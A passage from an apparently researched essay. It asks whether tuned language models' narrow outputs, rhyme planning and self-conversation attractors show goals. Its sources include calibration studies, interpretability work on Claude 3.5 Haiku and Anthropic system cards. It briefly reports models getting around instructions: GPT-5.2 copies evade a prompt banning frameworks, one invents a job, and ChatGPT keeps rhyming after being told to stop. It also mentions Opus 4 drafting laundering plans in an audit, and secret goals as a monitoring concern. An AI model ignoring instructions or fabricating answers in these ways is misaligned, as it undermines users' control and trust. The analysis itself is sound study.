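| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length. But same-model pairs still score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

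In their last experiment, they reworded the request in five ways. In one version they asked for a metaphor "drawing inspiration from an unexpected domain", in another they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in a third they asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five rewordings raised the measured variety. Among answers that could count towards any idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the labelling model could not classify about 40 per cent of the answers to the reworded requests, up from 20 per cent. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in the wording, or in answers too odd to classify.

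### Thirteen languages and a human baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The lack of human answers matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does so may be imitating people accurately.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline. It uses 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, with about three answers per prompt from different volunteers and 50 from each of 23 open-weight models.

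| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers are more alike by 0.093. They were more alike in every one of the 13 languages except Basque, where the people's answers were. The first row is harder to interpret because nobody asked one person to answer the same prompt 50 times, and people might repeat themselves a good deal too.

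Davey and colleagues found that one model's answers were more alike than different people's answers. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have made the models' answers look more alike. To check the result, Davey and colleagues counted shared four-character sequences, without an embedding model, and cut every answer to 500 characters. Cutting the answers barely changed the gap in similarity, which also appeared in every language.

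The gap was larger in languages a model was better at translating into. Some of the least repetitive models, such as a very small version of Gemma 3 writing in Japanese, were incoherent. Better models may repeat themselves more because they produce the same good answer more reliably, or because developers tuned them more heavily in the languages the models handle best. The study can't separate these explanations because it observed existing models without changing their training.

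### Shared favourites and defaults

If tuning had given each model its own goal, we would expect favourites to differ between developers. The river is a favourite across almost all the models, which suggests a common cause. Developers train their models on much of the same web text and tune them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also share data pipelines or have been trained on text that other models wrote, but do not settle on a cause.

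This is weaker evidence against a goal that the models share. Developers all reward answers that people like, and this similar training could give models similar goals as well as similar habits. Models from different companies that aimed to please their readers might well settle on the same familiar metaphor. Something particular to each model may also affect its answers, since answers from the same model are more alike than answers from different models.

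The rewording experiments provide a little more evidence. If a model were trying to get rivers into its text, we might expect it to answer a request for originality by writing about rivers in a more original way. A favourite that the model drops when the user asks for something else looks more like a default, the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt favours another. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea did become less common with the new wording, though it still accounted for about a third of the classifiable answers. The researchers identified the most common idea separately for each wording, so it may not have been the same idea as before.

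If a model drops a favourite answer, such as the river, when asked, that is evidence against a goal of producing that particular answer. It is little evidence about whether the model has a broader goal that the answer usually serves, because a model that aims to do what the user asks would also drop the river on request.

### Confident answers and correct answers

For questions with a right answer, a narrow distribution may only mean that the model usually answers correctly. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the fully tuned reasoning model solved 93 per cent of school maths problems on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that both models solved nearly all the problems when given 16 attempts, so tuning had mainly made the model more reliable.

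A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Two models can have the same entropy even if only one of them is overconfident. For example, both might give their top answer a probability of 0.95, but one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other only 60 per cent.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before tuning and much less so afterwards. The same happens in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers.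 The table shows three of the pairs, with the tuned models tested outside the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 4.3 points | 24.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 6.2 points | 38.4 points |

Across the six pairs, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The largest rise was in Gemma 3 4B, the model that nearly always picks 17. Higher accuracy therefore explains some, but not all, of the narrowing.

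Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when the user supplied the same answer. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked. This could look like a model defending its position, but a model that only predicts conversations might do the same, because people seldom give an answer and then immediately call it wrong.

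In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models are calibrated. As with the random numbers, an overconfident base model could reduce its prediction loss by lowering its confidence. For longer answers, the model must adjust the probabilities of all phrasings of the same answer together, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The researchers argue that it can learn to do this if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

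Researchers tested calibration by sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning, in more than 650 combinations of models, questions and styles of answer. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, but tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version tuned by imitation stayed fairly well calibrated, while further training on preferences made its calibration much worse.

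This supports the third premise of the 2022 argument, that training a model to predict text discourages unjustified confidence, and extends it from tokens to meanings. It also suggests that overconfidence would be a better clue than low entropy that a model had reward or preference training. But the clue isn't reliable, because Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every stage of Olmo 2's post-training harmed its calibration on trivia questions, including the first, which was imitation. They measured confidence by averaging token probabilities, which may partly explain the different result.

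Whether a reward causes overconfidence depends on how it scores answers. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer zero, and a model correctly assigns probability 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If it always gives A, it averages 0.60. Rewarding only correct answers therefore favours certainty. Many tests also give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so guessing never lowers a model's score.

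A Brier penalty works differently. It is the squared gap between the model's confidence c and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small Qwen and Gemma models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, and those trained with Brier-type rewards were well calibrated. Both groups learned from a reward, so overconfidence is a sign of a particular kind of reward at most, and still further from being a sign of a goal.

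### Identical statistics from a habit and a goal

None of these statistics can show whether a model's outputs depend on their consequences. A model that writes "time is a river" because the phrase is common in its training data could have the same entropy, similarity scores and calibration as one that picks the metaphor its readers would like best. The two models would behave differently only if something changed the effects of the usual answer.

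The rewordings that Schaeffer's team tried did not do that, since they asked for a different answer outright.

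## Whether narrow outputs are a sign of planning

A habit and a goal can produce the same output statistics, but there may still be a reason to expect narrow outputs from a system that pursues a goal. Anyone carrying out a plan with many steps has to be able to predict their own later actions. For example, there is little point in buying eggs for a cake unless you can predict that you will bake it.

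*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It argues that a model writing hundreds of tokens towards a goal must limit its uncertainty about the tokens to come, while a model predicting arbitrary documents must keep that uncertainty because the documents could continue in many ways. If tuning turns a predictor into a model that acts, we should expect it to narrow the model's outputs. The narrowness would then be part of acting well and not just a side effect of training.

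### Planning around one's own randomness

Li and colleagues use the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which gives the value of being in a state s:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When a model writes, the state is the text so far.

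If every action leads to the same mix of next states, the agent's choices don't change the sum, so planning doesn't help. If the agent can pick its next state, it does at least as well as it would with randomness added, because it can choose the best state instead of getting an average.

Much of the randomness a language model faces comes from sampling its own tokens. Suppose a model can open with a plain remark worth 6 points or with the set-up for a joke, which is worth 10 points if the right punchline follows and nothing otherwise. If the model will produce the punchline with probability 0.5, the set-up is worth 5 points on average, and the plain remark is better. If the probability is 0.9, the set-up is worth 9 points and is the better choice. The set-up is therefore worth using only if the model is likely enough to produce the punchline.

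Longer answers are also more likely to go wrong. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of sending the text off course, a 200-token answer goes off course 87 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that models in training therefore return to passages that earned a high reward before, because exploring is riskier.

This is a good argument that planning requires some narrowness, but it doesn't follow that tuned models' narrow outputs are a sign of planning. Training that favours safe passages could give a model a habit of using them, whether or not it plans ahead as it writes. The argument also doesn't imply that planning requires fixed wording. A planner only needs to be sure of what its plan depends on, so it can use any punchline that works, just as Gwern's chess grandmaster can choose among many moves that all keep the win.

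### Fixed passages in tuned models' answers

*Predicting vs. Acting* compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old models, with versions tuned by RLHF. The tuned models were worse at predicting text from nine collections, including chat conversations, and remained worse after further training on those collections. They also ranked candidate words less accurately. When the models had to guess the last word of a story passage, the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama made 10.0 wrong guesses on average before reaching the right word, against 7.6 for the base model. Scaling the logits would not have changed this ranking.

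When continuing its own text, a tuned model gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The tuned models concentrated probability this heavily only when continuing their own text. On human text, they spread it over about as many tokens as the base models did, or slightly more.

The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token string appeared in 60 per cent of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, nearly twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the answers shared a string of 25 tokens. To compare the order of these strings, Li and colleagues lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to compare DNA. They looked for "anchor spans" of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. On the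 question of how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all of the tuned model's answers contained several anchor spans in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's answers lacked this pattern, which Li and colleagues call an implicit blueprint.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of later tokens inside the network. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read some fact from a hidden state. Probes on the tuned model were better at predicting the tokens one, two and three places beyond the one it was about to write. But Li and colleagues point out that the tuned model's later tokens are easier to predict because its text is more predictable overall. Once text-davinci-002 has written "it is up to the", anyone who knows the phrase can predict "individual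 to decide" without access to a plan.

### Matching the models for variety

Shared passages might simply reflect a smaller stock of phrases. To check this, Li and colleagues adjusted nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. They used p = 0.7 for the base models and p = 0.9 for the tuned ones, which gave similar proportions of distinct four-token strings:

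| Model | Base, p = 0.7 | Tuned, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.5% | 44.2% |

The tuned models still shared more long passages. The 70-billion-parameter base model was also less confident than the tuned one, even on text generated by always choosing its own most likely token. Low overall variety therefore doesn't explain the result. The tuned models' outputs vary unevenly, with fixed passages separated by more varied ones.

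A form letter also has fixed sentences with names and details that change, and the person filling it in needs no plan beyond the next blank. A model that had learned a template for comparing programming languages could produce the same anchor spans in the same order. Distinguishing a plan from a template would require changing the point the model is writing toward and checking whether the words before it change too, which Li and colleagues did not do.

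### Gwern and Christiano on rhyme

Gwern and Christiano had already discussed a similar question in the comments on Conjecture's 2022 post. Gwern noticed that ChatGPT could write long stretches of flawless rhyme, almost always in four-line stanzas, and kept rhyming even when told not to. Gwern attributed this to raters, who can easily judge rhymes and had rewarded them, but also doubted that a model could rhyme so reliably if it looked for a rhyme only at the last word. Gwern strongly suspected that the tuned models looked ahead more than the base model did.

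Christiano guessed that base and tuned models do about the same amount of planning. A base model might foresee a few coherent ways for the text to continue but make the first word of each only slightly more likely, since real text usually continues in some other way. Tuning would then teach it to concentrate on those continuations because they regularly earn a high reward. Suppose the rhyming lines that a base model foresees have a total probability of 10 per cent. If tuning multiplied their weight relative to other lines by 81, their probability would rise to 90 per cent without the model looking any further ahead.

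Christiano thought ordinary access to the models would be enough to test this. Gwern expected it to be hard, because a model that planned more might still settle on the safest rhyme, and its output probabilities would look much the same as if it planned less. Gwern suggested the comparison as a good problem for interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network.

### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

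The best-known evidence of rhyme planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's computations with 30 million "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They traced how features influenced one another, then tested these influences by changing the features' activity in the real model.

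Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the line end with "a powerful habit" instead. In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which leads into the comparison.

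In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. When they injected "green" after a line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku wrote a line about a meadow.

This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because when the researchers changed the target, the words leading up to it also changed. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The method may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Haiku is also a tuned model, and the study had no base version to compare it with, so it can't settle the disagreement between Gwern and Christiano.

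### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why predicting a future token from a model's hidden state is not enough to show that the model is planning. A probe could easily predict the future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token, even though that model has nothing to plan. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

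Researchers tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects, with stories in which the model had to introduce an animal. Before Llama-3-8B began the sentence, a probe could often predict which of four animals it would name. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, fewer than 10 per cent of the stories switched to that animal. The probe had mostly detected information that the model didn't use, and the same could be true of the probes on Llama 2.

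In rhyming verse, too, a model may encode a coming word without using it to plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. But when they swapped in the hidden state from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63 per cent of lines. The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, still relied on the last word of the previous line as they wrote, which is also what we would expect if they were improvising.

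Smaller models may hardly use the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced the entire hidden state at the line break in small open base models. The rhyme changed to the new one in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin instead injected a feature for a rhyming word, the model usually wrote that word at the start of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin takes this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not as a refutation of it.

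### Base and tuned versions compared

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions among 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states of lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in the other. They then added that difference to the hidden state at the end of a poem's first line. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

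Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models, including the base models, restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Tuned models and larger models generally scored higher, and the researchers suggest that tuning may boost planning. The tuned models' higher scores fit Gwern's view, but they also fit Christiano's, because scores would also rise if tuning put more weight on rhyming lines that the base model already predicted.

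In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 for features that promoted a later token. They counted a feature as part of a plan if suppressing it early changed the next token and the tokens in between, and removed the later token. Among 60 coding problems that the tuned version solved, they classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. The base version solved all 11 problems with improvised solutions but only 7 of the 13 with planned ones.

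The base model sometimes failed even when it had planned. One problem required the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Both versions had features for the 2 in that formula, but the base model also had features for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. This looks very much like Christiano's suggestion that tuning gives more weight to a plan the base model already has. In another problem, the tuned model planned to sort some digits, while the base model headed toward a different function and showed no sign of the tuned model's plan. Reweighting explains that case less easily. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it, but their evidence comes from 13 problems in one small model, which is a narrow basis for the claim.

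Hanna and Ameisen found that neither the base nor the tuned versions of Qwen-3 were consistently better on tests of planning. Base models were slightly better at writing "an" when the next word would be "accountant". Tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, since tuning concentrates on maths. They suggest that reinforcement learning could still encourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" in pretraining continues from the correct "an" in the text, while a model that trains on its own writing has to continue from its mistake.

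There is a similar debate in research on mathematical reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly selected and refined reasoning patterns from pretraining, and produced no new ones in its experiments. But *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the question as unsettled and cites other work in which longer training led to behaviour that the base model never showed, even when sampled extensively.

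Christiano's account seems more accurate for the models studied so far. Base models already look ahead to some extent, and tuning works at least partly by selecting among the continuations they predict. But these comparisons don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation, and larger models tend to plan more, so the largest current models could be different.

### Planning without narrowness, and narrowness without planning

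Low entropy is a poor guide to whether a model plans. The base models in these experiments plan to some degree, even though base models generally have wider outputs than tuned ones. Nainani and colleagues also found that the tuned Gemma-2-2B improvised the rhyme when it completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit".

Complete collapse can even make a plan impossible to detect from the text alone. Suppose a model ends the couplet with "rabbit" or "habit" equally often, and its earlier words always suit the ending. The ending has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the earlier words remove all of that uncertainty, so an observer can see that the two vary together. If the model always ends with "rabbit", the entropy is zero, and the observer can't see whether the earlier words would change with the ending. The same text could come from a plan or from a memorised line. Even in the varied case,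 the match would not prove planning, because the model might choose each ending to suit the words it had already written. This is why the most informative experiments changed the target inside the network.

### From a planned line to an outcome

Planning a line of verse can be part of predicting it. Human poets choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict the earlier words better. For a simpler case, suppose the noun after an article is "accountant" with probability 0.8 and "banker" with probability 0.2. A model that anticipates this gives "an" a probability of 0.8 and has an average loss of 0.50 nats on the article. A model that gives "an" a probability of only 0.2, because "a" is more common in general, has an average loss of 1.33 nats. Training on prediction alone therefore favors looking ahead, even if the model is never rewarded for bringing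 about an outcome.

The target in all these experiments is also a word or a rhyme, which is part of the output and not an outcome such as a reader's approval. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Haiku will write a different line to reach a different word, but they did not test whether it would choose a different word if "rabbit" stopped having some effect on the reader. Arghal and colleagues' grid task comes somewhat closer to testing for an outcome, because its target is a place that the model's moves can reach.

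Planning matters to the question of goals because a model that used long texts to pursue an outcome would have to look ahead. Hanna and Ameisen mention secret goals as a reason to monitor planning as models grow, though they found little complex planning in Qwen-3. But a model can also plan to carry out a habit. ChatGPT may well have planned its rhymes, yet it kept rhyming for users who had asked it not to. If it had chosen rhyme to please those users, it should have stopped, unless it could not write unrhymed verse. It might still have been seeking approval from raters like those in its training, who preferred rhyme, but a habit that those raters had reinforced would produce the same poems.

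## Attractors in long conversations between models

Two copies of a chat model can talk to each other without a user or a task. If a model has a goal of its own, these conversations seem a good place to look for it, since little else should be directing what the model writes. Researchers who run them often find that they end in similar ways, and some have asked whether the models are trying to reach those endings.

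### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes pre-release tests of the two models. Researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them only a loose prompt, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

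The models' vocabulary was very uniform across conversations. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, an average of 96 times in each, and "eternal" appeared in 199. Emoji use varied more. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 per cent of the conversations, but one contained it 2,725 times.

Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 per cent is for the early turn to consciousness. For the spiritual ending, Anthropic says only "most". People sometimes quote the figure for the whole pattern. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a post that compares three explanations of the pattern, puts the share of conversations that reach bliss at about 100 per cent.

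The bliss state also appeared in Anthropic's automated audits, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one, the auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began with plans for darknet nodes and laundering cryptocurrency, and ended with lines about a gateless gate and a title of the Buddha.

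*Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, gives more detail on how conversations reach the bliss state. Bowman had written prompts meant to produce the apocalyptic prophecies he had seen in other people's transcripts, but he got almost none and found bliss everywhere instead. A prompt that steers the conversation elsewhere can prevent the bliss state. But models simply told to discuss a topic reach a natural stopping point, start to express gratitude for the discussion, and drift into bliss from there.

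So bliss is an attractor in the sense used here, at least for this model, because conversations reach it from many starting points, including some that researchers chose to steer them elsewhere.

### Later Claude models

Newer Claude models behave differently. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

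| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Anthropic counts only the ending in the top row as bliss, and found none in models from the 4.5 generation onward. The 32 per cent for Opus 4.1 can't be compared with "most" for Opus 4, because the earlier description was broader and included quiet spiritual exchanges.

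The topics and the use of emoji also changed between models. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, reported a result that is hard to reconcile with this. They ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the messages into six phases, and they counted the last two as bliss. Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases within the first half of its conversations and stayed there. So did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly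 stayed in earlier phases. The prompts and definitions were different, which may explain the disagreement about Sonnet 4.5. One of the two final phases is "symbolic compression", which might well include emoji exchanges that Anthropic would have put in another category.

If Claude models wanted bliss, later training removed the desire or stopped it from showing. Training can change goals as well as habits, so this is weak evidence either way. Still, the endings changed along with the models' favourite emoji, which makes the endings look more like a matter of style. Anthropic was unsure when to call such differences personalities and when to call them "trained stylistic tendencies". It also noticed "a lack of directedness" in all the models when they had no outside objective. Some pairs began by inventing a small task to do together, but this structure faded within a few turns. A model with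 a strong goal of its own should depend less on an outside objective to stay directed.

### Other developers' models

Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 have a more practical attractor. Given complete freedom, they design protocols and frameworks and revise them through numbered versions. In one conversation, each copy asked the other for details of its job in order to tailor a career plan. One pointed out that it had no job, and the other eventually made up an answer. When the opening prompt told them to talk about climbing, they began normally but ended up repeating to each other that climbing grades are local.

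These loops make sense if each copy treats its partner as a user. Both assistants then wait for instructions and offer to refine the last answer, and the exchange can go on indefinitely.

GPT-5.2 also returned to its habit after a prompt told the models not to design frameworks, write code or make structured lists, and asked for a natural conversation. By turn 22 they had produced a branching procedure for deciding what to do with ten minutes. This looks more like pursuit of a goal than anything in the Claude conversations, because the models got around a restriction, but a strong habit can also outlast an instruction given many turns earlier. ChatGPT also kept rhyming after it was told to stop. When a prompt with the same prohibitions also told the models to talk about climbing, they stayed on that topic, though in very technical detail.

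Public checkpoints from different stages of the Olmo 3 models' training give some idea of how training affects these endings. At a late stage of imitation training, all five test conversations ended in two identical messages repeated in turn. After preference training, the conversations were more varied and had no clear attractor. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five ended in calm, meditative fragments. Five conversations per checkpoint is a very small sample, but the tightest loops came from imitation training, which counts somewhat against treating an attractor as a sign of training on outcomes.

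### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested more systematically whether each model's conversations end in a characteristic way. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In self-play, both debaters were copies of one model, and in mixed play, they were different models. They converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model wrote more than what the debate was about.

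To see whether the models ended self-play in separate regions, they calculated a score for each model A:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final message of A and one of B, the nearest other model. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

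The formula doesn't support that reading. The average squared distance between two sets of points can be broken down as

D(A, B) = (distance between the centres)² + W(A) + W(B)

so the score can never be less than 1. Suppose two models both end at −1 half the time and at +1 half the time. Each has a spread of 1. Half of the pairs are 0 apart and half are 2 apart, so the average squared distance is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and the score is 2, even though the two models end in exactly the same places.

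Claude Opus (1.84), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81), Grok 4.1 (1.55) and Nemotron all scored below 2. For each of these four, the centre of the nearest model's region is closer to its own centre than its final messages typically are, so the regions may overlap. Scores above 2, such as Claude Haiku's 2.31, could mean that the centres are far apart or that the neighbour's final messages are very spread out.

Other evidence from the same experiment is more convincing. In a plot of the conversations, those from different models start in a shared region and drift apart over the 20 turns. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, each model's conversations ended in a similar region. Conversations from different models still drifted towards different regions when two neutral discussants replaced the supporter and opposer. The endings therefore depend on the model and not only on the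 debating roles, though it is uncertain how distinct some of them are.

In mixed play, some models moved much further towards their partners than others. Ko and Geiping drew a line from the point where model A ends a debate with itself to the point where model B does, and measured how far along it A ended when it debated B. A value of 0 means B had no effect in that direction, and 1 means A moved all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Across 17 pairings, the two final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came 68.0 per cent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

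Models also moved in directions unrelated to this line, by about 0.8 times its length, though some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. The pull was visible in what the models wrote. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when talking to Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves.

### Small biases amplified by repetition

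*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), by the writer Scott Alexander, gives a simple explanation of the bliss attractor. Alexander compares it with what happens when ChatGPT copies an image of people hundreds of times. Each copy is slightly distorted, and the distortions tend in one direction. Series that start from pictures of quite different people end in grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias towards depicting diversity, too small to notice in one image, which accumulates because each output becomes the next input. If Claude has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, a conversation with itself should amplify that bias in the same way.

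We can check the idea with a model that has no goal at all. Suppose we score the warmth of each message from 0 to 1, and every reply follows the rule

warmth of reply = 0.9 × warmth of last message + 0.1

A conversation that starts at 0 has a warmth of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n turns.

| Turns | Warmth from a cold start | Warmth after a disturbance to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
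| 20 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Suppose the warmth of each reply is 0.9 times the warmth of the previous message, plus 0.1. The warmth then approaches 1 from any starting point and recovers from any disturbance. The rule doesn't specify 1 as a target; 1 is just the value it leaves unchanged. Each reply depends on the message before it and would be the same if the conversation were about to end. A marble in a bowl also settles at the bottom and returns there after a push, so convergence and recovery don't show that a model has a goal.

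The rule also explains why the bias is hard to see in ordinary use. If a user keeps asking factual questions with a warmth of 0, every reply has a warmth of 0.1. The bias never accumulates, because each new question returns the warmth to 0. In Alexander's example, a question about flatworm genetics gets an answer with no detectable spirituality.

Bowman and Fish found this account plausible, but Fish was surprised that one trait dominated so completely when a model must have many slight biases. The post on three explanations suggests some reasons. Each turn might make the conversation simpler, make it refer more to itself, or leave less to disagree about. "Everything is one" does all three, so a slight preference for agreement could lead to mystical statements even in a model with no special interest in mysticism.

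Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each model exaggerates what the other just wrote, the conversation should become more and more manic. Instead, it becomes manic and then calms down, until the models exchange many empty messages and perhaps a single candle emoji.

A second trend is enough to produce this. Suppose replies also get shorter by a tenth each turn, starting from 200 words, because there is less left to say. At turn 30 the warmth is 0.96, but the reply is only 8 or 9 words long. Warmth multiplied by length, a rough measure of exuberance, rises from zero to a peak of about 50 at turn 7, then falls to 8 by turn 30. No one has shown that Claude's conversations work like this, and with enough trends we could fit almost any pattern. But a rise followed by a fall isn't evidence against amplification in general.

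### Loops that nobody would call goals

The paraphrasing loops that Wang and colleagues studied converged with no plausible goal. They measured how regular the alternation was by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, with a score of 1 meaning that the two are identical. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and Llama-3-70B, the least regular of the models, still scored 0.60.

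The loops also persisted when the researchers altered the text. Replacing 5 per cent of it with synonyms after every round lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Other reversible tasks also produced loops, and translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87.

Wang and colleagues also lengthened the loop by telling the model to make each new paraphrase differ from both the current text and the one before it. The model could no longer return to the version from two rounds earlier, and the text settled into a cycle of three versions. This is what we would expect if the model picks the easiest wording the instruction allows in each round. The result gives no evidence that the model was trying to keep a cycle going.

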